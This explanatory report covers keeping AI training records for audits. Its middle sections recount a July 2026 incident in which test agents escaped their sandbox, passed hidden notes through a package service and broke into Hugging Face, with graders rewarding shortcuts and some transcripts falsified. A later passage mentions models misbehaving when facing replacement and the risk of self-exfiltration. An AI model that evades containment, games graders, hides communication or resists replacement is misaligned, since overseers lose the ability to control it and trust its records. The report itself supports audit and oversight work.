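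### The end of Neptune's hosted service

Neptune sold a tracker for very large training runs, and OpenAI was one of its users. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would acquire the company. Neptune told its other customers that it would close its hosted service in early March 2026 and delete any data left there, which gave them about three months to export their runs.

Three months is plenty of time for a team in the middle of a project to save its runs, but it may not be enough for a company whose old runs belong to engineers who have left, because someone has to know that the account exists and decide which runs to keep. A retention rule that sets a period but relies on an outside service therefore needs a plan for the service closing.

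Exporting a log can also weaken it as evidence. While the log sits on a supplier's server, someone other than the developer holds a copy and knows when each entry arrived. The exported log is a file under the developer's own control. It remains useful to engineers, but as evidence it is closer to a spreadsheet, unless the supplier signed the export or the developer lodged its hash with a third party on the day of export.

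### Checkpoint managers

Trackers usually hold numbers and small files, while a separate program saves the checkpoints. These programs' defaults differ widely. AMD's Primus, through TorchTitan, keeps only the latest ten checkpoints, while NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel keeps all of them.

NVIDIA's default is safer for an audit, but developers may not keep it for a large run. A trillion-parameter run that saves 12 TB of checkpoints every hour produces 288 TB a day, and the obvious remedy is to limit how many recent checkpoints the program keeps. With the limit set to two, the program keeps the two newest checkpoints and any older ones linked from the main folder. It maintains a link there to the checkpoint with the best validation score.

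That link moves whenever a later checkpoint scores higher. If step 9,000 beats a previous best from step 3,000, for example, the step 3,000 checkpoint loses its protection. The archive therefore tends to lose checkpoints that were once the best, which are natural places to look for the start of a later change. An engineer can protect a checkpoint by adding another link by hand, but only before the program deletes it.

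A complete NeMo checkpoint contains nearly all the training state needed for a replay, but copies in remote object storage lack the random-number and data-loader state, which stay on the local file system. NVIDIA also warns that files written inside a Docker container, a sealed software environment, disappear when the container exits unless the engineer has connected an outside folder. A team that trains in a container without an outside folder and sends its checkpoints to object storage could have many checkpoints but no exact starting point for a replay.

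Exported weights cause a smaller problem. NVIDIA recommends converting only the final checkpoint into the standard format that other programs can load, and by default the conversion saves each weight at the precision of the original model file. If training used 32-bit weights and the original file had 16-bit ones, the exported copy loses half the bits. An auditor cannot resume training from it exactly, and its hash will not match the training copy's. The developer can link the two copies by recording both hashes and the version of the conversion program.

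### Code, data and model registries

Git, the usual system for tracking code, is the most reliable part of these records. It identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash that depends on the files and on the previous commit, so changing a file changes the hash. A tracker that stores the hash identifies the exact version of the code but doesn't preserve it, because someone with enough rights can rewrite a project's history, and Git eventually discards commits that nothing refers to. Engineers also often launch runs with uncommitted edits, in which case the hash alone points to code that the run did not use. Weights & Biases can save these edits as a separate file.

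Training data are too large for Git, so DVC, an open-source tool for versioning data, stores the data elsewhere and puts a small text file with their hash and size into Git. DVC uses MD5, an old 16-byte hash that reliably detects accidental changes. But researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an insider who prepared both in advance could swap them unnoticed. SHA-256, a newer hash, has no known weakness of this kind.

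A model registry is a catalogue of finished models, with a version number for each and usually a link to the run that made it. Teams attach movable labels such as "production" to versions. If the registry stores only each label's current position, an auditor cannot learn which model customers were using on an earlier date. Some trackers also draw a lineage graph, which connects datasets, runs and models, but the graph contains only the connections that scripts declared, so it misses files that a script reads directly from a shared folder.

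### One run through the tools

Suppose an engineer starts a run from a Git commit with one uncommitted edit. The run uses Weights & Biases and NeMo AutoModel, reads its data from a shared folder and saves checkpoints to object storage. At step 6,000 the engineer lowers the learning rate, and at the end the team registers the final model. In the table, "editable" includes records that an ordinary user with the right permissions can delete.

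| Record | Where it ends up | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Committed code | Git, with its identifier in the tracker | Captured |
| Uncommitted edit | A file attached to the tracked run | Captured but editable |
| Settings | The tracked run, if the script passes them on | Captured but editable |
| New learning rate at step 6,000 | The tracked run, if the script logs the value | Captured but editable |
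| Reason for the new learning rate | A chat message or someone's memory | Not captured |
| Error at each step | The tracked run | Captured but editable |
| Weights and optimizer state | Object storage | Captured but editable |
| Random-number and data-loader state | The training environment's local disk | Not captured in the archive |
| Contents of the training files | The shared folder, where anyone may replace them | Not captured |
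| Data order | No list, though the seed, code and original files could rebuild it | Not captured |
| Model attempts in reinforcement learning | Nowhere, unless the script saves them | Not captured |
| Final weights | The model registry | Captured but editable |

The gap in the records of training files is the easiest to close, because sending a hashed manifest to the tracker before the first step takes a few lines of code. Preserving the files themselves takes about 60 TB for 15 trillion tokens, which is only as much as five full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Recording the reason for the learning-rate change takes almost no storage, but the program would have to reject new settings in the middle of a run unless they come with a written explanation.

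### Turning a tracker into audit evidence

A tracker becomes evidence when the people whose work it describes can no longer change it without leaving a trace. A common method is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ∘ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the *i*th entry, H is the hash function and ∘ again means joining end to end. If someone alters the entry for step 500, its hash and every later hash change. Someone could still cut off the last thousand entries, because the remaining chain would be consistent. To guard against this, the developer can send the newest hash to an outside party once a day. Over a 90-day run, that is 90 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than three kilobytes.

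A digital signature shows who made an entry. The logging service signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The training team must not have the secret key, or it could sign a false history. Anthropic says it now signs all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless fault, and that it has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. The company built these to detect tampering with models in use. The same idea could tie each reinforcement-learning attempt to the checkpoint that produced it, though Anthropic has not announced such a plan. A signature doesn't show that the signed data is accurate, and SciCheck's tests showed how easily invented training statistics can pass for real ones.

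Deleting checkpoints should require different permissions from training. A checkpoint manager that enforces a retention limit deletes files with the same rights as the job that wrote them, so an error in one settings file can erase a run's history. The developer can avoid this by copying selected checkpoints to a separate account where the training job can add files but not remove them. When a file's retention period ends, the archive can delete it and keep a short entry with its hash, the deletion date and the rule that applied. An auditor can then tell that the checkpoint existed and that its deletion was routine.

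The retention period should start when a model leaves service, not when its training run ends. If a company keeps logs for one year after training but sells the model for two, it cannot use them to investigate a fault that users discover in the second year. Later models may also inherit data or weights from earlier ones, as happened with the goblins, so the retention period for a parent model's records should not start until its last descendant has left service. Anthropic's separate commitment to preserve the weights of released models does not cover the intermediate checkpoints, logs and configurations from training.

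These protections cover only runs recorded in the tracker. A script that never contacts it leaves no entry to sign or chain, and the "eyes on everything" goal covers insiders who might have reason to avoid the tracker. On a shared cluster, however, a scheduling program such as Slurm assigns processors to every job and can log who submitted it, when it started and how many machines it used. To find unrecorded runs, an auditor can compare that log with the tracker's entries and ask about any large job that appears only in the log.

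## Reinforcement-learning records and the Hugging Face incident

An experiment tracker can show that a model's average score rose during reinforcement learning, but it usually doesn't show what the model did to get those scores. The model's attempts are the training data at this stage, and no manifest can list them in advance because each one depends on the model's weights when it is generated.

### How a single score changes the model

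Suppose a toy model can complete a task honestly or take a shortcut, such as copying the answer from a file that the developer thought it could not reach. One weight, *w*, sets the probability *p* of the shortcut:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʷ)

If *w* is −2, the model takes the shortcut about 12% of the time. After each attempt, a scoring program called a grader gives a score, and the training algorithm compares it with the average for the task. In a simple version of the algorithm, an attempt that used the shortcut changes the weight by

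change in w = step size × (score − average score) × (1 − p)

With a step size of 1 and an average score of 0.5, if the grader misses the shortcut and gives a 1, the weight rises by 0.44 and the model takes the shortcut 17% of the time. If the grader catches it and gives a 0, the weight falls by 0.44 and the probability drops to 8%. The model uses the new weight for its next attempt, so each shortcut the grader misses makes further shortcuts more likely.

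To explain why a model habitually takes shortcuts, an auditor needs its training attempts, their scores, and the versions of the grader and the environment (the files, tools and simulated computer the model works in). If the developer repairs the grader halfway through a run, the same attempt can score 1 before the repair and 0 after it, and a shortcut may exist in only one version of the environment. The record should also identify the checkpoint that produced each attempt, because training systems often generate attempts on some machines while updating the weights on others. An attempt used in step 5,000 may therefore come from the weights at step 4,990.

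An auditor with the right checkpoint and random seed could in principle make the model repeat an attempt instead of reading a stored copy. This does not work if the attempt involved something outside the model, such as a web page that has since changed or a message from another agent.

### The size of the records

Transcripts take up little space compared with checkpoints. Suppose a trillion-parameter model goes through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 1,000 attempts per step, or 10 million attempts in all. If 99% of the attempts run to 50,000 tokens and 1% are agent tasks of 5 million tokens, each group contributes about 500 billion tokens, for a total of about 1 trillion.

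| Record | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | 1 trillion tokens at 4 bytes | 4 TB |
| The probability the model gave each token | 4 bytes per token | Up to 4 TB |
| Scores, with identifiers for the checkpoint, task, environment and grader | 200 bytes per attempt | 2 GB |
| Time of each action | 200 actions per attempt, 8 bytes each | 16 GB |
| Environments | 20,000 tasks at 1 GB | 20 TB |
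| Full checkpoints | One every 100 steps, 12 TB each | 1,200 TB |

Without the checkpoints, these records total 28 TB, which would cost about $3,300 to store for ten years at Amazon's cheapest archive price. Storing the checkpoints would add about $143,000. Records of agents that work through a screen take up more space. If every attempt included 100 screenshots of 200 kilobytes each, the images would add 200 TB, or about $24,000.

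The token probabilities justify their 4 TB of storage because they let an auditor check the labels that record which checkpoint wrote each transcript. The auditor loads the labeled checkpoint, recalculates the probabilities for a few passages and compares them with the stored ones. If they differ by more than rounding error, the transcript came from other weights or someone has changed it.

### The July 2026 break-in

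In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the events in a technical report the following month. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible.

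The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Agents stuck on their tasks found they could use it to leave notes for one another and reach the internet. They then turned to Hugging Face for material that might help them pass. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed it on July 21.

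Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. A test does not normally update a model's weights, so the agents' habits must have predated the test, and OpenAI had to look for their origin in earlier training runs.

### What the training records showed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement-learning runs for several research models in May and June, and one of these models drove most of the break-in. According to the technical report, the first related behaviour appeared in training runs in May. On May 8, an agent in one run could not open the files linked in its spreadsheet task. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On May 12, an agent in another run left a note asking other agents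 to upload a missing database file it needed. Agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and by May 26 some had reached the internet.

OpenAI can date the first note to the minute, although the message board no longer existed when the company investigated. OpenAI had taken the damaged Artifactory installation offline on July 5 and preserved its storage, then started a new, empty installation. Outside investigators later wrote, based on what OpenAI told them, that the switch had erased all the messages. Both accounts could be true if the old messages survive in the preserved storage or if the timings come from other logs, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators explain the discrepancy.

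The technical report also lists a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on April 20, the first known case of its kind. The runs for the new research models began in May and June, so the April file probably came from another model, and the behavior may predate the run that produced the main research model. The same list links the May 12 note to an evaluation, but the main text places it in a training run. A reward can reinforce what an agent did only if the attempt was part of training, so each transcript should be labeled as training or evaluation.

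OpenAI did find attempts in training that earned rewards for similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no such function. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader marked the attempt as successful.

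To find out how common this was, OpenAI used AI monitors to review the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past attempts. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents probed their environment in forbidden ways increasingly often during the part of training that OpenAI charted. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

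This is good evidence that the behaviour grew during the run and that graders sometimes rewarded it. Whether the rewards caused the growth is less certain. OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, but that would raise the count throughout the run rather than make it climb. A change in the tasks could make it climb. If developers added harder tasks or a larger number of broken ones later in the run, agents would have had more reason to probe. Someone with the task and environment versions could check this by comparing the same tasks early and late in the run. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July, and transcripts and scores alone can hardly support a stronger claim.

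### Six days with the transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the same events. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

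OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May training runs, and nearly all of the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, but they couldn't trace where the inclination to do so came from. One researcher suggested that agents obeyed each other because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings, but following that up was outside the investigation's scope.

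The transcripts still let the investigators form their own view of the motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Many already had a correct answer but expected the grader to reject it because they had not found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check. With only the agents' answers and not their reasoning, investigators would have struggled to explain why agents that could already pass kept going for days.

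OpenAI's choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators could learn. For the first two visits it supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 for the third visit, covering agents that had touched the main message board. This set still left out agents that never found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and withheld some of the figures as confidential, so an outside reader cannot calculate what share of each model's agents took part. An auditor comparing two models, or two checkpoints of one model, needs to know how many attempts each made, including the uneventful ones.

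The records themselves had several gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's work but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them by another method, which it checked against 20 exact times. In the worked example, storing the time of every action would have taken 16 GB for the whole run. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its simulated computer had restarted. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the machines that stored it, so METR could not rule out that agents had deleted or edited messages.

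METR estimates that agents made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors read.

The hardest part was reading the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read a transcript of 5 million tokens (about 3.75 million words), and more than 160 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 at that length. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, but one missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. A later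 investigator with a better model might reach different conclusions from the same files, which is a reason to keep them after the first investigation ends.

METR used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, that comes to about $60 per million tokens of evidence. The figure is presumably this high because the team's agents reread the same material many times and the credits also paid for experiments. At that rate, studying the trillion tokens in the example run would cost about $60 million, while archiving them for ten years would cost less than $500. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of OpenAI's own, larger investigation at $4 million to $15 million.

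An auditor of a whole run would have to sample it, and would need about 30,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens in one attempt out of 10,000. A keyword search takes far less work, and OpenAI used one to find the agents on the board, but the auditor must already know which words to look for. Monitoring during the run does part of the work earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. If the developer saves the monitors' alerts and links them to the transcripts, an auditor can start from those.

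### Tracing a behaviour to a training run

METR considers its access an excellent precedent for outside investigations, but it investigated only what the agents did in July. A root-cause investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and, if possible, to the tasks and rewards in them.

An investigator would start with the training runs that led to the model. OpenAI refers to "a training run that contributed to" the main model, which implies there were others, and the file of April 20 suggests that the investigator should go back further than May. The investigator would also need to find out whether the research model had fed into commercial ones, for example by generating training data for them, which was also outside METR's scope.

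Next, the investigator would test saved checkpoints from each run on the same tasks. Suppose the checkpoint from step 4,000 probes its environment in 2% of attempts and the one from step 5,000 in 6%. With 50 attempts each, that difference (one case against three) could easily be chance, but with 2,000 each (40 against 120), the investigator can be confident that the model's behavior changed between those steps. The investigator can then read the transcripts from that interval to find which tasks produced the probing and which graders rewarded it.

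OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT. A difference between two checkpoints therefore means little unless the investigator tested both with the same instructions, tools and limits on reasoning. The record of the original test should include these conditions.

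The strongest evidence would come from resuming training at step 4,000 with a corrected grader that gives the shortcuts no reward. If the probing then stays at 2%, the rewards were probably responsible. Resuming requires the full training state from the earlier checkpoint, along with the tasks and environments. In the example run, it also means repeating 10% of the reinforcement learning. The model's attempts would differ each time, so the investigator would need several runs with both the original and the corrected grader to separate the effect of the rewards from chance.

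OpenAI preserved at least some of the necessary records. It moved the research model's family of checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It does not say whether that family includes regular saves made during each run or only the versions that researchers were using. The company also did not have a complete list of the checkpoints at first. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work on this model family, then found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on July 29.

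### Write-once storage and the missing retention period

On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend storing agent transcripts in tamper-proof form, such as write-once storage, to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. OpenAI also says it is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case for a training run would have to cite evidence from that run, and write-once storage would let a reviewer check that the evidence had not changed since it was recorded.

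The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, so they would have applied to the May runs but not to the ExploitGym runs, which were tests. Write-once storage does not fix a transcript that is false or incomplete when the system saves it. A second record from the machine that ran the agent's commands would help, if the agent could not access that record.

Write-once storage requires choosing how long the lock lasts, and neither the Indian Express nor OpenAI's two August posts give a period. With a 30-day lock, OpenAI could have deleted the transcript of the May 12 note as early as June 11, more than five weeks before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. With a 90-day lock, protection for any transcript behind the April 20 file would have ended on July 19, the day of the security alert. The May 12 transcript would have been protected until August 10, a few days before METR's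 last visit. A developer that has to explain an incident to a regulator may need the records for longer.

OpenAI's October announcements focused on containing agents and detecting problems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company restarted its most advanced training on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI had earlier left some connections open for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own test agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. Logging can therefore give agents a way out. A safer design would have a separate system collect the transcripts from outside the agent's environment and send nothing back.

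Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the new monitors on recorded activity from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated test environment), more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have checked the monitors this way if it had deleted the transcripts once the agents' test was over.

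OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November 18, says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after an agent in training reached the internet in September. After such an event, a developer can continue from the current weights or, if it kept one, return to an earlier checkpoint. Press accounts of the autumn announcements mention no retention period or schedule for keeping intermediate checkpoints, but the September guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the company's own sandboxes, so some must be kept at least long enough for that.

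Outsiders may soon see more of these records. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

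Apollo's assignment comes closest to a root-cause investigation. One claim Apollo will test is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of the company's interventions in training. He objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Because OpenAI selects the checkpoints, Apollo would also need a list of those it did not receive and those the company has already deleted. The agreement allows Apollo to publish the limits of its work, including questions it could not assess.

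## Theft and misuse of archived checkpoints

The checkpoints that outside evaluators want to test would also interest thieves. Developers have lost control of model weights before, but in the two best-known cases the files came from outsiders who had received a copy, not from an archive of training checkpoints.

### Leaks and insider cases

In early 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers, officials and members of civil society who applied for access. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the web forum 4chan posted a link to the entire package soon after applications opened. Vice called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, and reported that Meta did not deny it. The copy apparently came from somebody with approved access, not from a break-in to Meta's servers. Meta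 had no way to take back the files people had downloaded.

The second leak, in January 2024, came from a customer of the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a firm with early access, VentureBeat reported. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight with fewer digits to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy, but this did not stop people from using it. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. Despite its age and reduced precision, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early community tests, according to The Decoder.

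In August 2026, federal prosecutors asked a judge to sentence Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to nearly six years in prison for stealing AI trade secrets (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). Ding asked for home confinement, pointing to his acquittal on economic espionage. In October, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (Atkins, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, 2026). According to a court filing, he had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, 2026). The charge has not been proven. Neither case, as reported, involves stolen weights, but an archive's configurations and data logs also contain trade secrets.

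Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, also lets a rival copy much of that model's ability without stealing any files. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. A company that can do this has less reason to steal archived checkpoints. But the new model is only an imitation, and it learns only from answers that the product's safeguards let through.

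### What each record is worth to a thief

The final weights are the most useful file for a thief who only wants to run the model. According to a study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The study cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer's monitoring and filters do not come with the file, and the thief can undo much of the safety training by training the model further.

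A thief who steals a checkpoint from before safety training does not have to remove that training, but the checkpoint's value depends on the stage it comes from. At the end of pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the thief still has to do the later stages of training. A "helpful-only" variant is more dangerous because it follows instructions and lacks the released model's guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that researchers often use such variants to evaluate models. It also describes the fear that an insider could pass a model's weights to a foreign government.

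The value of an intermediate checkpoint depends on its position in the run. If a developer keeps 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints from pretraining, the tenth is of little use except to researchers. The last 50 cover the final 5% of the run, and most of them are probably almost as capable as the finished base model, so a thief would need to steal only one of them.

Optimizer state is useless without the matching weights, but a thief who has both can continue training smoothly. If the optimizer state is missing, the effect fades as training continues. In the toy model at the start, the optimizer's memory shrinks by a tenth at every step, so a missing −0.2 would fade to about −0.001 after 50 steps. Large models use optimizers with longer memories, and restarting those from zero can cause a period of badly sized updates. A skilled team can get through that, so optimizer state is less useful to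 a thief than to an auditor who wants an exact replay.

The rest of the full training state may save the thief more. The position in the data shows which text the model has already used, and the configuration contains settings that the developer may have found through months of experiments. The archived weights are also stored at full precision, whereas the copy that serves customers may not be precise enough for further training. A thief who took the full state 90% of the way through a $100 million run could finish it for about $10 million, given suitable data and enough processors. Few criminals have those, so mainly states and rival companies would benefit from the extra material.

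Data logs and configurations cannot run as a model, and a rival who steals them still has to pay for the training. However, they are small enough to carry easily, and RAND notes that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorised. In a later report, RAND says that training know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation, but that the problem is manageable. Agent transcripts carry a different risk because some describe working attacks. For example, OpenAI's transcripts from July record how its agents got into Hugging Face.

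### Whether an archive adds much risk

A thief can undo much of a deployed model's safety training, so an older checkpoint of the same model offers little that the deployed weights do not. The deployed weights are also more exposed, because the company must keep them online to serve customers but can disconnect an archive from every network. A thief who could reach both would normally take the deployed weights.

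This argument holds only if the company guards its archive as well as its product. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes taking copies that nobody has secured properly, such as leftover training checkpoints. RAND also cites precedents from other fields. Attackers found Uber's user data in backups on a less secure system, and a thief took a laptop on which a US government employee had copied the records of 17.5 million veterans and service members. In July, OpenAI found another checkpoint in use after it thought it had shut down the whole model family, which suggests that AI developers lose track of copies too.

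A planned archive could reduce the number of checkpoint copies that no one carefully controls. A developer with no archive policy still has checkpoints in researchers' folders. With a policy, it can move the ones worth keeping into one place, list them and delete the rest.

The longer an archive is kept, the more likely it is to be breached. If the chance of a breach is 1% each year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Old models lose commercial value as newer ones overtake them, but a model that could help someone build a weapon keeps that ability. Its theft becomes less harmful once equally capable models are freely available, though whoever sets the retention period cannot know when that will happen.

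Versions without safeguards also weaken the argument that the thief gains nothing new. If the thief posts the file online, as happened with LLaMA, it reaches people who lack the skill and money to remove safety training and who are unlikely to rob a well-guarded archive themselves. They get a model that needs no further work. An archive may also hold models that the company decided not to release, which have no public weights for comparison. Ordinary checkpoints of a product already on sale probably add little risk if the company protects them as carefully as the product, but helpful-only variants and unreleased models need stricter protection.

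The thief could also be an AI agent. Transformer describes the worry that a model might copy itself to an outside server along with the company's weights and research code. Storing old checkpoints in an archive that the training network cannot reach would at least keep the agent from copying them.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should be able to stop.

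| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with 256-bit encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central storage locations, with at most 20 people able to copy the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave |
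| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |

RAND's security levels address insider threats only from SL3 upward, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Encryption and a locked data centre are therefore not enough to protect an archive if one storage administrator can copy everything. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

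One SL3 measure suits audits well. RAND suggests letting authorised people run any code on the weights inside a secure system that releases very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. A 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, so extracting it at that rate would take more than 140 years. An auditor who replays a segment inside the system needs to take out only a 32-byte hash, and the limit also allows roughly 100,000 tokens of test answers an hour. The limit hinders research into the model's internal workings because that research can produce large amounts of data. RAND acknowledges that popular software for this work requires full access to the weights. For such cases, it proposes an isolated room where researchers can work freely but cannot bring in or remove electronic devices.

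There is little evidence on how well developers meet these levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety frameworks had not yet set out concrete security plans. In a later report, RAND says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels for training know-how, but this is a cautious guess about a related problem. Transformer calls the companies' cybersecurity "lacking". None of these is a developer's own claim to meet a given level, although some state laws now call for information from developers about weight security. If a company makes such a claim, an auditor should ask whether it covers the archive, backups and research copies, or only the weights used to serve customers.

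### Anthropic's preserved weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of keeping them available grows with their number, but storing their weights is cheap. At the archive price used earlier, one 2 TB copy of a trillion-parameter model costs about $24 a year.

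Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models partly because some users value particular models and researchers can learn from comparing old and new ones. In tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that preserving models will make this less likely. It also raises the more speculative possibility that the models have interests of their own. These reasons have little to do with audits. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcript with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

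The commitment does not describe how Anthropic guards the archive or who can open it. It lasts as long as the company does, so the collection will grow and Anthropic cannot reduce the risk by deleting old models. The archive also covers unreleased models in significant internal use, some of which may have weaker safeguards than the public ones. Auditors can rely on the commitment to preserve each released model's final weights, but not the intermediate checkpoints or other records of its training.

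thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that tying the promise to Anthropic's lifetime leaves the models' fate tied to the company's. He suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights if it closes, until releasing them is safe. The same question applies to training records, which a bankrupt developer's creditors might sell or simply delete.

### Protections and their cost to an auditor

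**Encrypted cold storage** keeps files disconnected from everyday systems and encrypts each with its own key, which the developer stores elsewhere. A thief who takes only the files cannot read them. The main drawback for auditors is delay, because someone has to approve the request, fetch the file and decrypt it. The developer should hash each checkpoint before and after encryption. The hash of the encrypted file lets an outsider confirm that it is intact without reading it, and the hash of the original confirms that decryption has restored it correctly. RAND's SL5 forbids any spare method of recovering a key, which improves security but means that losing the key would make the evidence permanently unreadable.

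**Split keys** prevent any one person from opening the archive alone. In a simple version, the key is 7 and is hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x. The developer gets the point (1, 10), the auditor gets (2, 13), and a custodian gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where x = 0, but one holder can't, because many lines pass through any single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. The auditor needs another holder's help to open a file, so an investigation can stall if that person is slow or unwilling. If two holders lose their shares, nobody can open the archive.

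Rebuilding the key also puts all of it on one machine for a moment. This should happen inside the secure system where the auditor will work, and the developer should re-encrypt the file with a new key afterwards.

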